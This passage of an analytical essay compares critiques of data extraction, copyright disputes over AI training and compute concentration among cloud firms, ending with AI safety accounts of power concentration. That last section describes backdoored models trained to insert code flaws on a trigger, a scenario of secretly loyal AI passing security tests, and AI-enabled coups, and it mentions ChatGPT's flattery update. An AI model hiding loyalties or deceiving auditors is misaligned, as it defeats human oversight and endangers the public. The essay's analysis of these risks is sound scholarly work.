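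The low price lets the platform profit from buying data even when sharing it does more harm than good. Suppose a unit of information is worth 1 to the platform and a unit of privacy is worth 1.5 to each of you. Ideally, no data would change hands. But the platform can pay each of you 1.5 × 0.275, or about 0.413. Each of you loses privacy worth 0.893 and ends up 0.48 worse off. The platform makes a profit of about 0.365, far less than the 0.96 that the two of you lose. Refusing on your own wouldn't help, because the other person's disclosure alone would leave you worse off by 0.32 × 1.5, or 0.48. In this example, both users sell unless each values privacy at more than about 2.16 times what the information is worth to the platform. When the correlation is above roughly 0.85, the platform pays less in total for two people's data than it would for one person's.

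Acemoglu and colleagues find that users disclose too much because of what other users have disclosed, and that competition between platforms doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. This supports Zuboff against Doctorow on whether breaking up the big firms would reduce data collection, though for a different reason from hers.

The result depends on Acemoglu and colleagues' assumption that the platform gets whichever stable outcome it prefers. At a price of 0.413, it would also be stable for both users to refuse. If the other person refused, you would want at least 0.75 for your data, so you would refuse too. Two people who could negotiate together would refuse, which is one reason some reformers want people to bargain over data collectively. The waste also arises only if some people value their privacy more than the platform values the information. If everyone valued privacy less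 than that, sharing would be efficient, though the platform would still get the data cheaply.

Viljoen could use this model, but it doesn't capture everything she objects to. It would represent Cara's greater danger as a higher value on privacy, as if it were a matter of taste, and a large enough gain to the platform could outweigh it. Viljoen considers an arrangement that exposes Cara to violence because she is Black unjust, however much the doorbell company earns.

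### How the law made data free to take

Firms often take data without offering anything in return, whereas in the model the platform has to offer at least a free service. In *Between Truth and Power* (2019), Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that the law has allowed this by treating data about people as a kind of public domain, a raw material that belongs to nobody until someone collects it. Once a firm has collected and processed the data, trade secrecy and contracts prevent others from accessing it. Viljoen quotes Cohen's description of this as a "quiet revolution", which turned data and algorithms into property in practice though not in name.

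US copyright law doesn't let anyone own a bare fact, and companies can keep their customer files secret. Together, these rules let a firm gather facts about millions of people for free and then refuse to show them what it made from the facts. Each rule makes sense on its own. Newspapers would need permission to report a price if facts could be owned. Companies also have good reasons to keep their customer files secret.

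In Cohen's account, the rise of surveillance capitalism depended less on what Google discovered in its logs than Zuboff's history suggests. Data was a free resource for any firm that could afford the computers, because legislators and judges had left it free. They could also decide to change that.

### Data colonialism

In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), the media and communication scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that data colonialism continues the seizure of land and labour by European empires, and they mean this as more than a metaphor. Technology firms describe data as exhaust that users leave behind, as if it belonged to nobody, much as settlers declared inhabited land empty. They also compare terms of service to the Requerimiento. Spanish conquerors read this declaration aloud, in Spanish, to people who couldn't understand it, and then took their land.

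For Couldry and Mejias, the resource is now human life, in rich countries as well as poor ones. Viljoen quotes their description of an attempt to "turn all human lives and relations into inputs for the generation of profit". Couldry and Mejias point out that colonial silver and land came before industrial capitalism and helped to make it possible. They expect data colonialism to prepare the way for another form of capitalism, though we can't yet tell what it will look like. Their second book, *Data Grab* (2024), presents the argument to a general audience and applies it to AI. It borrows four steps from strategy games: explore, expand, exploit and exterminate.

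An obvious weakness of the analogy is that a firm copying a search record leaves the user with everything she had before, whereas a farmer loses the field that a settler takes. Couldry and Mejias answer that people do lose a part of life that nobody else tracks and uses, and that no one can be a self without it. The two-person model is a more precise answer, because both users keep all their data and still end up 0.48 worse off. Copying can therefore harm people, but this doesn't make the harm similar to losing the land that feeds a family.

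Violence is a more serious problem for the colonial comparison, and the word "exterminate" draws attention to it. Colonial powers killed and enslaved people on an enormous scale, and data firms have done nothing comparable. Couldry and Mejias agree, but they distinguish the function of colonialism, which was to appropriate resources, from the means it used. In their view, firms can do without force because people already depend on their services and courts already enforce their contracts.

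This reply saves the analogy but makes it less informative. If taking resources on unequal terms is enough to count as colonial, much ordinary business is colonial too, and the word no longer distinguishes data collection from the rest. Colonialism also usually involved foreign rule, which is absent when an American company collects data from Americans. Couldry and Mejias could respond that ordinary business grew out of colonialism, and that the profits from data still go mostly to the United States and China. Both points are reasonable, but they describe an unequal world economy in which data is one resource among many.

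### "Empire of AI" and the people who label data

The colonial analogy is more convincing when someone traces a particular supply chain. Karen Hao, a journalist who has reported on OpenAI for years, does this in *Empire of AI* (2025). She compares AI developers to empires because they claim resources that aren't theirs, including the work of writers and artists, and because they rely on cheap labour. She adds that they dominate research in their field and justify all this by promising progress for everyone, though they don't practise the open violence of the old empires.

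Hao's reporting on data workers is the strongest evidence for the colonial comparison. Around the end of 2021, workers in Kenya employed by the outsourcing company Sama read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and self-harm so that OpenAI could train software to filter out such text. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2. Some described lasting psychological damage. Sama said that they had access to therapists. Hao also describes how labelling companies recruited in Venezuela while its economy was collapsing, when many educated people would accept very low pay for each task.

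A defender of the industry would say that these workers chose the job and that some of them had no better offer. Hao argues that companies looked for places where people had no better offer. The clothing industry has done the same for decades, though, so the low pay has little to do with data itself. Developers also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and check specialist problems, and pay them far more. Developers clearly value human judgement, and what they pay for it depends on how easily they can find someone else to provide it.

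Hao ends the book with a different way of collecting data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, wanted software to recognise speech in Māori. It asked speakers to record themselves reading phrases, and some 2,500 people who shared the project's purpose gave about 300 hours of speech. The broadcaster kept control of the recordings so that the community could decide who used them and for what. The project is a small working example of what Viljoen recommends.

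### Training models on other people's work

Most of the text used to train language models came from people who never decided to contribute it. Developers copied it from websites and books. The images used to train picture generators also came largely from the web.

The same photograph can serve different purposes. Clearview AI scraped pictures of faces from the web to build software that identifies people for the police. According to a complaint that Viljoen cites, it collected more than three billion. Clearview closely resembles her imaginary tattoo company. The developer of an image generator might use the same pictures to train software on what faces look like in general, without needing to know who the people are.

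When a firm wants general capability, privacy is often no longer the main issue, and copyright owners have the clearest legal claims. In 2024 three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books. According to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, which in US law permits some copying without the owner's consent. But he held that Anthropic had infringed the authors' rights by keeping more than seven million pirated books in a central library.

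Anthropic faced possible damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars and settled for $1.5 billion. Another judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. It covers more than 482,000 books and pays about $3,000 for each (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). Authors and publishers had filed claims for about 91 percent of the books. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated copies (Thubron, *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*). About 350 authors opted out, several of them hoping to win more on their own (Los Angeles Times, *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors*, 2026).

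Under the settlement, Anthropic pays for pirating books but not for training on them. Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, which Alsup found lawful. By his reasoning, a developer owes an author the price of one copy. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) points out that Alsup did not decide whether a developer may pirate a book if it uses the copy only for training.

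Developers have done less well in some later cases. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, and it ruled against ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had built a legal search engine using headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw service. The court found that this harmed Westlaw's business and a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data, according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*. ROSS had argued that the law permits copying as an intermediate step towards a new product. The National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* reports that the court disagreed, holding that such copying must be necessary to reach material that copyright doesn't protect, and that ROSS had chosen the headnotes only because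 they were easier to use than the freely available judicial opinions. The court expressly left open the question of generative models, which produce new text instead of returning passages from existing opinions.

On December 4 another appeals court revived a lawsuit by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet against OpenAI. The sites allege that OpenAI downloaded their articles with software that kept the main text but removed the author's name and the copyright notice. Infobae's *Un tribunal de apelaciones reactivó la demanda de dos medios contra OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judges decided only that the sites had suffered enough harm to sue, and left the question of fair use for later. If the allegation is true, it is a literal case of turning people's work into ownerless material.

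Governments are divided over who should have a say in AI training. The US Department of Justice sided with OpenAI and Microsoft in the New York Times' lawsuit, telling the judge that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. In India, OpenAI argued that the courts had no authority over its training because its servers were abroad. Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Delhi High Court rejected this argument in July 2026 but refused to order an immediate remedy for the news agency that had sued. The decision matters to the colonial critique because a firm that could avoid a country's law by keeping its servers abroad could take that country's material on its own terms.

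Williams (2026) notes in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that US courts still haven't settled whether developers may train generative models on copyrighted work. So far the record fits Cohen's account fairly well, because developers have mostly remained free to train on text they acquired lawfully, with the support of the executive branch. The authors did get paid, unlike the people whose searches trained Google's forecasts, but they held a property right that those people didn't have. Someone who appears in a scraped photograph usually can't claim copyright either, because it belongs to the photographer.

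### When the aim is general capability

Even a complete victory for copyright owners would leave out many of the people a model affects. Suppose a developer pays a translator for permission to train on her work. The model translates well enough that a second translator, whose work the developer never used, loses his clients. Like Ben, he was not a party to the deal and received none of the money.

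The first translator could not have protected him by refusing either. One person's work adds so little to a large model that the developer can do without it, so she would lose the fee and change nothing. This case has the same structure as the two-person case, except that people lose income instead of privacy. The loss also affects people the developer knows nothing about, so a right to see or delete their own data is nearly useless to them.

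Viljoen's theory handles this change better than Zuboff's because it never depended on anyone's inner life. It also allows that training can be justified. Cheap translation helps many people, including some who could never have paid a translator, and a public authority might decide that these benefits justified the loss of work and compensate those affected. Viljoen's objection is that a private developer makes this decision alone. The developer resembles a Watercorp that offers some of the benefits of Waterorg but sets the price and the rules itself.

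The colonial thesis only partly fits AI development. Developers have taken material from nearly everyone who has written in public, and few of those people gave permission. But the articles and forum posts remain online, where anyone else can copy them too, so access to public text is a poor explanation for why so few firms lead in AI. A university could download most of the same web pages, but it couldn't afford the computers to train a leading model on them.

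## The infrastructure view: power from computing capacity and capital

Some critics trace the AI industry's power to computing capacity that universities can't afford. This capacity, known as compute, consists mostly of specialised chips in data centres and is used to train and run AI models. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, has made this argument most fully. Its co-founder Meredith Whittaker worked at Google for more than a decade and is now president of the messaging service Signal.

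### How scale came to favour large firms

Whittaker's 2021 essay *The Steep Cost of Capture* traces the influence of large technology companies on AI research to 2012, when a program called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its method was decades old, and it succeeded mainly because there were now more labelled images and faster chips. Large technology companies had the most of both, so they hired leading researchers and, in Whittaker's account, steered the field towards methods that needed these resources. Her account fits the years after 2012 better than it fits AlexNet itself, which came from the University of Toronto, ran on two graphics cards made for video games and learned from images that academics had collected.

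*Artificial Power*, AI Now's survey of the industry, argues that newcomers have changed the industry little (Brennan, Kak and West, 2025). OpenAI came to depend on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google, although both had looked like challengers.

The research group Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips, counting them in equivalents of Nvidia's widely used H100. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter, mostly in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Critics sometimes give higher figures. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, credits Whittaker with the claim that four firms control 90 percent, well above Epoch AI's figure for five.

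The firms that own the chips often rent them to others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (million H100 equivalents) | 90 percent range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Parent company |
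| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Parent company |

These estimates add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI puts the total in operation worldwide at roughly 16 million, or 12 million if new chips take longer to install, so the five developers were using between 38 and 51 percent of it. The cloud companies therefore have many other uses for their chips, but a developer that needs a million of them has few places to get them.

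### From cloud contract to dependence

An AI developer has to reserve computing capacity a year or more before it has the customers to pay for it, so it needs investors. A cloud company is an obvious investor because the developer spends much of the money on that company's computing capacity.

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the company's servers. If running those servers costs $6 billion, the company has in effect paid $6 billion for a stake that would cost a pension fund $10 billion. It can also report $10 billion in sales. Tom's Hardware's *The FTC is concerned about Big Tech-AI startup partnerships* reports that this "circular spending" worried the FTC. Such spending lets cloud companies outbid ordinary investors and makes demand look stronger than it is.

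Actual deals are only partly circular. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft's cloud (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*). In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which added $100 billion to its contract with Amazon's cloud (The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026)). In both cases the developer promised to spend at least twice what these investors put in, so the rest has to come from customers or other investors.

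Cloud companies also gain rights through their investments in AI developers. FTC staff studied three partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, which had involved more than $20 billion of investment by January 2025. The FTC reported that the cloud companies had gained shares of equity and revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted, to exercise some control or to have the developer's business exclusively. Prior (2026) reports in the Foreign Policy Journal that Microsoft booked $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. OpenAI itself was reportedly earning about that much a year in spring 2026.

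Cloud companies also distribute AI models. A company that wants to build a customer service tool on Anthropic's model, Claude, can buy access through its existing Amazon account. Amazon bills the company, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. In that half-year, Anthropic spent about 55 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing and at least another 17 cents on fees to sales partners. Much of that money went to the same three companies.

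The toolmaker now depends on Anthropic for the model and on Amazon for access to it, while Anthropic depends on Amazon for chips. Switching to a different model may not help much. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that models that appear to compete can run on the same cloud, so customers see more variety than the infrastructure has.

### Control without ownership

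Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, studies how companies control others they don't own. She calls the largest technology firms "intellectual monopolies", which profit from knowledge that many organisations produce together. For example, universities and start-ups do research with Microsoft or Google, but usually only the large firm has the data, computers and customers to exploit all the results. In a 2024 briefing for the British think tank Common Wealth, Rikap applies this idea to the cloud companies' investments in AI start-ups.

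Amazon's position at Anthropic fits her description well. Its shares carry no votes, its stake is capped at 12 percent, and it has neither a board seat nor an observer, according to Mint's *Explained*. But Anthropic has to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic warns investors that moving its work elsewhere would be costly and time-consuming, and that its suppliers, which sell rival models, could favour their own. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported that the company was struggling to get enough capacity as the cloud providers increasingly saw it as a competitor.

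OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 is better evidence that a supplier can use such a position. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft, which had no board seat, offered jobs to him and any staff who wanted to follow. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. The employees had their own reasons to want him back, but Microsoft could make their threat credible because it had the computers they would need.

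Suppliers depend on developers too. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts Oracle's AI computing contracts at about $300 billion, all from OpenAI. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would be in serious trouble. The AI Now Institute itself describes a shift from exclusive deals to "mutual dependence". In April 2026, OpenAI won the right to run ChatGPT on other companies' clouds (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft's alliance fractures as cloud exclusivity deal ends*). Anthropic uses four kinds of chip, rents from SpaceX and, under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, has begun leasing capacity in data centres that other partners run for it (UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*).

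Spreading the contracts across suppliers gives each one less power over Anthropic but doesn't reduce the total cost. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $46 billion. To pay for the deals, it has to more than double its revenue or find someone willing to cover the difference, and that need can shape its decisions even if no supplier gives it orders.

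A small customer is in a weaker position than either developer. Anthropic can negotiate with Amazon, but the maker of the customer service tool usually has to accept standard terms from both. Marciniak does not consider concentration wrong in itself, but he thinks it becomes a kind of private government when people need a service, can't easily replace it, can't see how the provider makes decisions and have nowhere to appeal.

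### Rent or profit?

Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, thinks arrangements like these have replaced capitalism. In *Technofeudalism* (2023) he argues that the largest platforms make their money mainly by charging rent for access to something they control, rather than by making and selling goods. Apple, for example, takes up to 30 percent of many app sales without making the apps. Varoufakis calls such fees "cloud rent" and compares the sellers to vassals who hold land from a lord. He calls ordinary users "cloud serfs" because their unpaid posts and clicks make the platform more valuable. The French economist Cédric Durand made a related argument in 2020.

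Morozov, who criticised Zuboff for paying too little attention to capitalism, rejected the feudal comparison in a 2022 essay for New Left Review. He argues that Google is an ordinary capitalist firm because it spends heavily on research and equipment to produce a service and beat its rivals, whereas a feudal lord could collect dues without doing so. He also argues that capitalists have always combined profit with rent and seizure, so the existence of rent doesn't show that capitalism has ended.

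The AI industry's finances mostly support Morozov. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon expected to spend some $300 billion on data centres and AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025). Unlike farmland, chips become outdated within a few years, so these companies could lose a great deal if demand fails. Amazon's fee for selling Claude resembles Varoufakis's rent, but some of it pays for billing, security and support, and nobody outside the company can tell how much is a charge for access alone without knowing Amazon's costs. Even that charge would be compatible with capitalism, because firms in a capitalist economy can also collect rent on scarce assets.

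AI Now focuses more on who bears the losses than on what to call the system. It argues that the large firms have arranged to gain whether or not AI succeeds, because they own stakes in the developers, can turn some data centres over to other work, and pass part of the cost to the public. Indiana exempts data centres from its 7 percent sales tax on electricity for up to fifty years. A 1,000-megawatt centre there would spend about $493 million a year on electricity, so the state would give up more than $1.7 billion in tax over fifty years. AI Now also blames data centres for a 37 percent rise in household electricity bills in Georgia. That claim is less convincing because customers there were also paying for two new nuclear reactors.

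Brennan and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that AI had no profitable uses and that none were on the horizon, but Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. Over the first half of that year, it kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, compared with 12 cents a year earlier. Its operating losses in other periods came mainly from research and training. Its net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year came mostly from accounting charges on convertible notes. Critics can no longer base the case for a bubble on a lack of paying customers, but a bubble is still possible because a company with a good product can promise to buy far too many chips.

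### How open is "open" AI?

Anyone can download a model with open weights and run it without the developer's permission, but David Gray Widder, Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Open (for Business)* (2023) that this gives people less independence from large companies than it seems to. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes their explanation that AI systems need expensive, specialised resources, which are now "pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies". Anyone with a laptop can change and rebuild most open-source programs, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights can run and adjust it but often can't see the training data and can rarely afford to train a replacement.

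Widder and colleagues distinguish degrees of openness. Some research groups publish the weights, the code and the training data. Meta released only the weights of its Llama 2 model, under a licence that required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. Openness can also benefit the firm that grants it. Researchers worldwide build models with PyTorch, a free programming toolkit that Meta created, so Meta can easily use their improvements and hire people who already know its tools.

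Widder and colleagues accept that open releases let people inspect, reuse and extend a model. How independent this makes users depends on the cost of running the model. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, just storing them takes 13 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A hospital could buy that hardware and keep its patients' conversations away from every AI developer, but a household would have to rent it, probably from a cloud company.

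Open weights weaken developers much more than they weaken the owners of infrastructure. An organisation that runs its own copy of a model also depends on someone else to pay for the next version, and a developer that gives models away this year can stop next year.

### Is data or compute the scarce input?

Developers need both text and compute to train a language model. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers make the best use of a given amount of compute when they train on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, for every parameter. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens calculations, so a developer with 100 times as much compute should make the model ten times larger and train it on ten times as much text.

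Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

By Hoffmann's rule, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, and training it would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ calculations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at full speed. If OpenAI had devoted every chip it was using at the end of 2025 to this training run, at 40 percent of full speed, it would have needed about 15 months. Compute therefore still limited a single training run more than data did. But OpenAI's compute had grown about fourfold in each of the two previous years. After another year of growth at that rate, it could train on the entire stock in under four months.

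Developers can partly replace human text with synthetic data, which is text written by models. But Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose the rarer parts of what they had learned. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that keeping the original human text in the mixture prevents this loss.

Tasks that software can grade have helped more. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained on problems with checkable answers without first showing it worked solutions. The model's score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. But it had to attempt each problem many times, so the method eases the shortage of text by using more compute. This strengthens the infrastructure view.

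Anthropic tells investors that "the availability of compute" will be the main limit on supply (CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*). It has an interest in saying this because it is asking them to pay for compute, but its spending is consistent with the claim. At least two thirds of its computing budget in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use.

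### Does user data compound?

Zuboff's account of AI describes a loop in which more data brings more customers, who then supply more data. The best evidence on this loop comes from web search. In 2024 the US judge Amit Mehta found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and that this helped it give better results. Hunt Allcott and colleagues later used Microsoft's search logs to estimate that if Google had to share its data, Microsoft's Bing would improve but its market share would probably not change much. User data can improve a product, but after a certain point it seems to matter less than habit and default settings.

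The loop from user data to better models looks weaker still among chatbots. Anthropic built models that competed with OpenAI's although it had far fewer consumer users and, until August 2025, didn't train on their conversations without permission. Meta became a leading developer only recently, despite having billions of users. User feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and it traced part of the problem to training on users' thumbs-up ratings.

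The loop may be stronger for work that people rarely describe in public, such as the steps an accountant takes to close a company's books. A developer whose model does this job every day could learn from the model's mistakes, but most developers exclude business customers' data from training by default.

Money compounds more visibly than data does. Marciniak describes a loop in which compute produces better models, which attract customers whose payments buy more compute. Anthropic earned 40 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing at the start of 2025, and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. More users help a developer whether its advantage comes from data or money, but the money loop would work even if the developer deleted every user conversation.

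### Rivals, prices and changes of rank

DeepSeek matched a recent OpenAI model in January 2025, which seemed to refute the view that outsiders can't keep up with the companies that control infrastructure. It reported that the final training run of the underlying model cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier experiments and research. Chinese developers and Mistral have since published the weights of capable models, and Amazon did the same with Ergo on December 1, 2026. The best open-weight models are now only some months behind the leading models.

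AI Now replies that cheaper models help the cloud companies, which can run them at lower cost and sell more of them because demand rises when prices fall. On the day Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 percent over DeepSeek, shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Rikap made the same case in a 2025 briefing listed on Common Wealth's *AI & Tech* page. The briefing's subtitle says that competition in AI "favours the US companies who dominate the cloud".

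This reply works for companies that sell computing or own a route to customers. Google can put its Gemini model in front of everyone who uses its search engine, even if another company makes a better one. But if models become nearly interchangeable, a developer that sells only models loses much of its power over prices and rules. AI Now's argument also risks becoming impossible to refute, since both expensive and cheap compute are taken to benefit the cloud companies. Their share of the world's chips is a better test. It had reached 71 percent by the end of 2025, and a sustained fall would count against the theory.

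Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they seem. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5, and that it made such cuts while preserving its margins. The company passed on some of its savings but kept a large profit on each sale. It could do this partly because it had too few chips to meet demand.

The ranking of the developers has also changed, and ownership of compute doesn't explain the change. At the end of 2025 Anthropic was using about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI. By the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic was taking in nearly $3.9 billion a month, while OpenAI's revenue was reportedly about $2 billion a month in April. Meta and Google own huge numbers of chips, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have competed with them for years while owning almost none. A developer needs compute to compete, but research skill and the choice of product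 have a lot to do with which developer leads.

### What remains of the data critique

Personal data is not the scarce input for general-purpose models. This contradicts Zuboff's claim that dominance in AI "wholly depends" on extracting it.

The reply that surveillance profits paid for the chips is more convincing. The AI Now Institute likewise traces the AI boom to "the legacy of the surveillance business model". Google amassed the world's largest holding of AI compute while earning most of its revenue from advertising, and it has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic. Profits from predicting clicks have thus helped fund a developer that began without advertising. This history applies to only part of the industry, since Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle made their money mainly from software, retail and cloud services.

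The critique's objections to what firms do with the data also still apply. In Viljoen's example, the harm to Ben is the same whether the company that helped the police detain him owns its chips or rents them from Amazon. Behavioural data still determines which advertisement Meta shows to whom, and generative AI makes it cheap to produce a different version for each audience.

The cost of compute could give developers a new reason to exploit what they know about their users. Revenue from subscribers and business customers may not cover hundreds of billions of dollars of capacity. Developers already hold records of what people have asked for, worried about and planned to buy, and advertisers would pay to reach those people.

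## The AI safety account of concentrated power

Many AI safety researchers worry about a future in which companies and governments need hardly anyone, whereas a company that depends on advertising needs billions of people to keep using its services.

At present, no ruler can govern without other people's cooperation. A president who wants to arrest his opponents needs police officers to make the arrests, officials to keep the records and taxpayers to fund them, and any of these people can refuse, stall or tell a journalist. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, special forces commanders would not storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this dependence spreads power through a society even under a dictator, and that AI able to replace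 soldiers and officials would end that dependence. Zuboff makes a similar argument about industrial firms' dependence on their workers.

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group, or even one person, seizes state power using AI systems in place of human supporters. This would take far more capable systems than existed in April 2025, when Forethought, a research organisation, published the report. The systems would have to beat the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and also control robots that could replace soldiers. Forethought expects such systems to be numerous. If by 2030 an AI system needs no more computation than a human brain, one developer could run 1 to 10 billion copies. Each could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption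 that AI systems will be as efficient as the brain.

### Machines that take orders

A leader could openly insist on AI systems that obey him. Forethought imagines an army that buys robots in a hurry during a crisis with a rival power. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state but never specifies which takes priority. This makes no difference in ordinary times, but if the head of state orders the robots to surround the legislature, they may comply because they were not clearly trained to refuse.

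Training military robots to put the law first is not an easy fix, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities themselves disagree about what the law is. Today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. To replace those operators safely, an army would need machines that sometimes refuse a commander who insists that his order is legal. Many people would be uneasy about that too, since such machines could refuse legal orders by mistake.

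AI systems could also secretly serve someone. Forethought thinks this would most likely be an executive at a leading AI developer. In this scenario, the executive replaces his engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions, then tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models do the same to their successors, and a descendant of these models eventually controls the army's drones. The drones pass every security test and later act on his order. The army's inspectors have little chance of preventing this, because the loyalty was built into the software long before the army considered buying it.

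In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, reported a small-scale demonstration of part of this. They had trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not remove the behaviour. But their trigger was simple, whereas a secretly loyal system would have to recognise opportunities to act and hide from people looking for it. Forethought judged that the deception developers could train into models in 2025 was basic and easy to discover. It worries more about a developer whose AI is much better than its auditors' AI, because the auditors might then be unable to find what the developer had hidden.

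Plotters would also gain from having AI that nobody else has. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to fall as training gets more expensive and as governments merge projects for security. A developer that automates its own research might also get far ahead of the rest. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. But the field hasn't narrowed since then, as Meta has joined it and open-weight models are only some months behind.

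If AI made research progress ten times as fast, a developer that kept a model to itself for six months would gain a lead equal to five years of progress at today's pace. Access could also narrow inside the company. Employees now use the newest models because they need them for their research. Once AI does the research, executives could keep the best models for themselves, with few employees left to object.

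A coup would not require a fully automated army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. The plotters would still have to deter or defeat any human soldiers who chose to resist, so an army that automates slowly keeps some of the protection its soldiers provide against a coup.

### Money and confusion as routes to power

*Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, is about a danger larger than the seizure of one government, in which a very small group makes the important decisions about the future and nobody else can check it. 80,000 Hours ranks this problem among the most pressing in the world. Besides power grabs such as the coups Forethought describes, the paper covers an economic route and what it calls epistemic interference, which means damage to people's ability to understand what is happening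 and act together.

In the extreme economic case, one company or country outgrows the rest of the world. No company today earns as much as 1 percent of world output. If one did, and then doubled its income every year while everyone else's grew by 3 percent, it would match the rest of the world combined after about seven years and earn 99 percent of the total after about fourteen. If its income grew by 10 percent a year instead, matching the rest of the world would take about seventy years. This route therefore requires extraordinary growth and a long monopoly during which rivals fail to copy the company. The company would also have to buy land, electricity and minerals, which would make the sellers richer. 80,000 Hours acknowledges complications of this kind and calls the economic routes it describes quite speculative.

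Epistemic interference can happen without a deliberate campaign. Developers might keep their best systems secret, or events might move too fast for anyone without advanced AI to follow. People may come to rely on AI advisers that favour the company that made them, either because the company trained them to or because nobody checked. Someone with superior AI could also lobby each member of Congress with individually tailored arguments and offers. 80,000 Hours considers epistemic interference the least studied of its routes to concentrated power and doubts that it would be enough on its own. How much it contributes depends partly on how well AI can persuade people, which researchers can measure.

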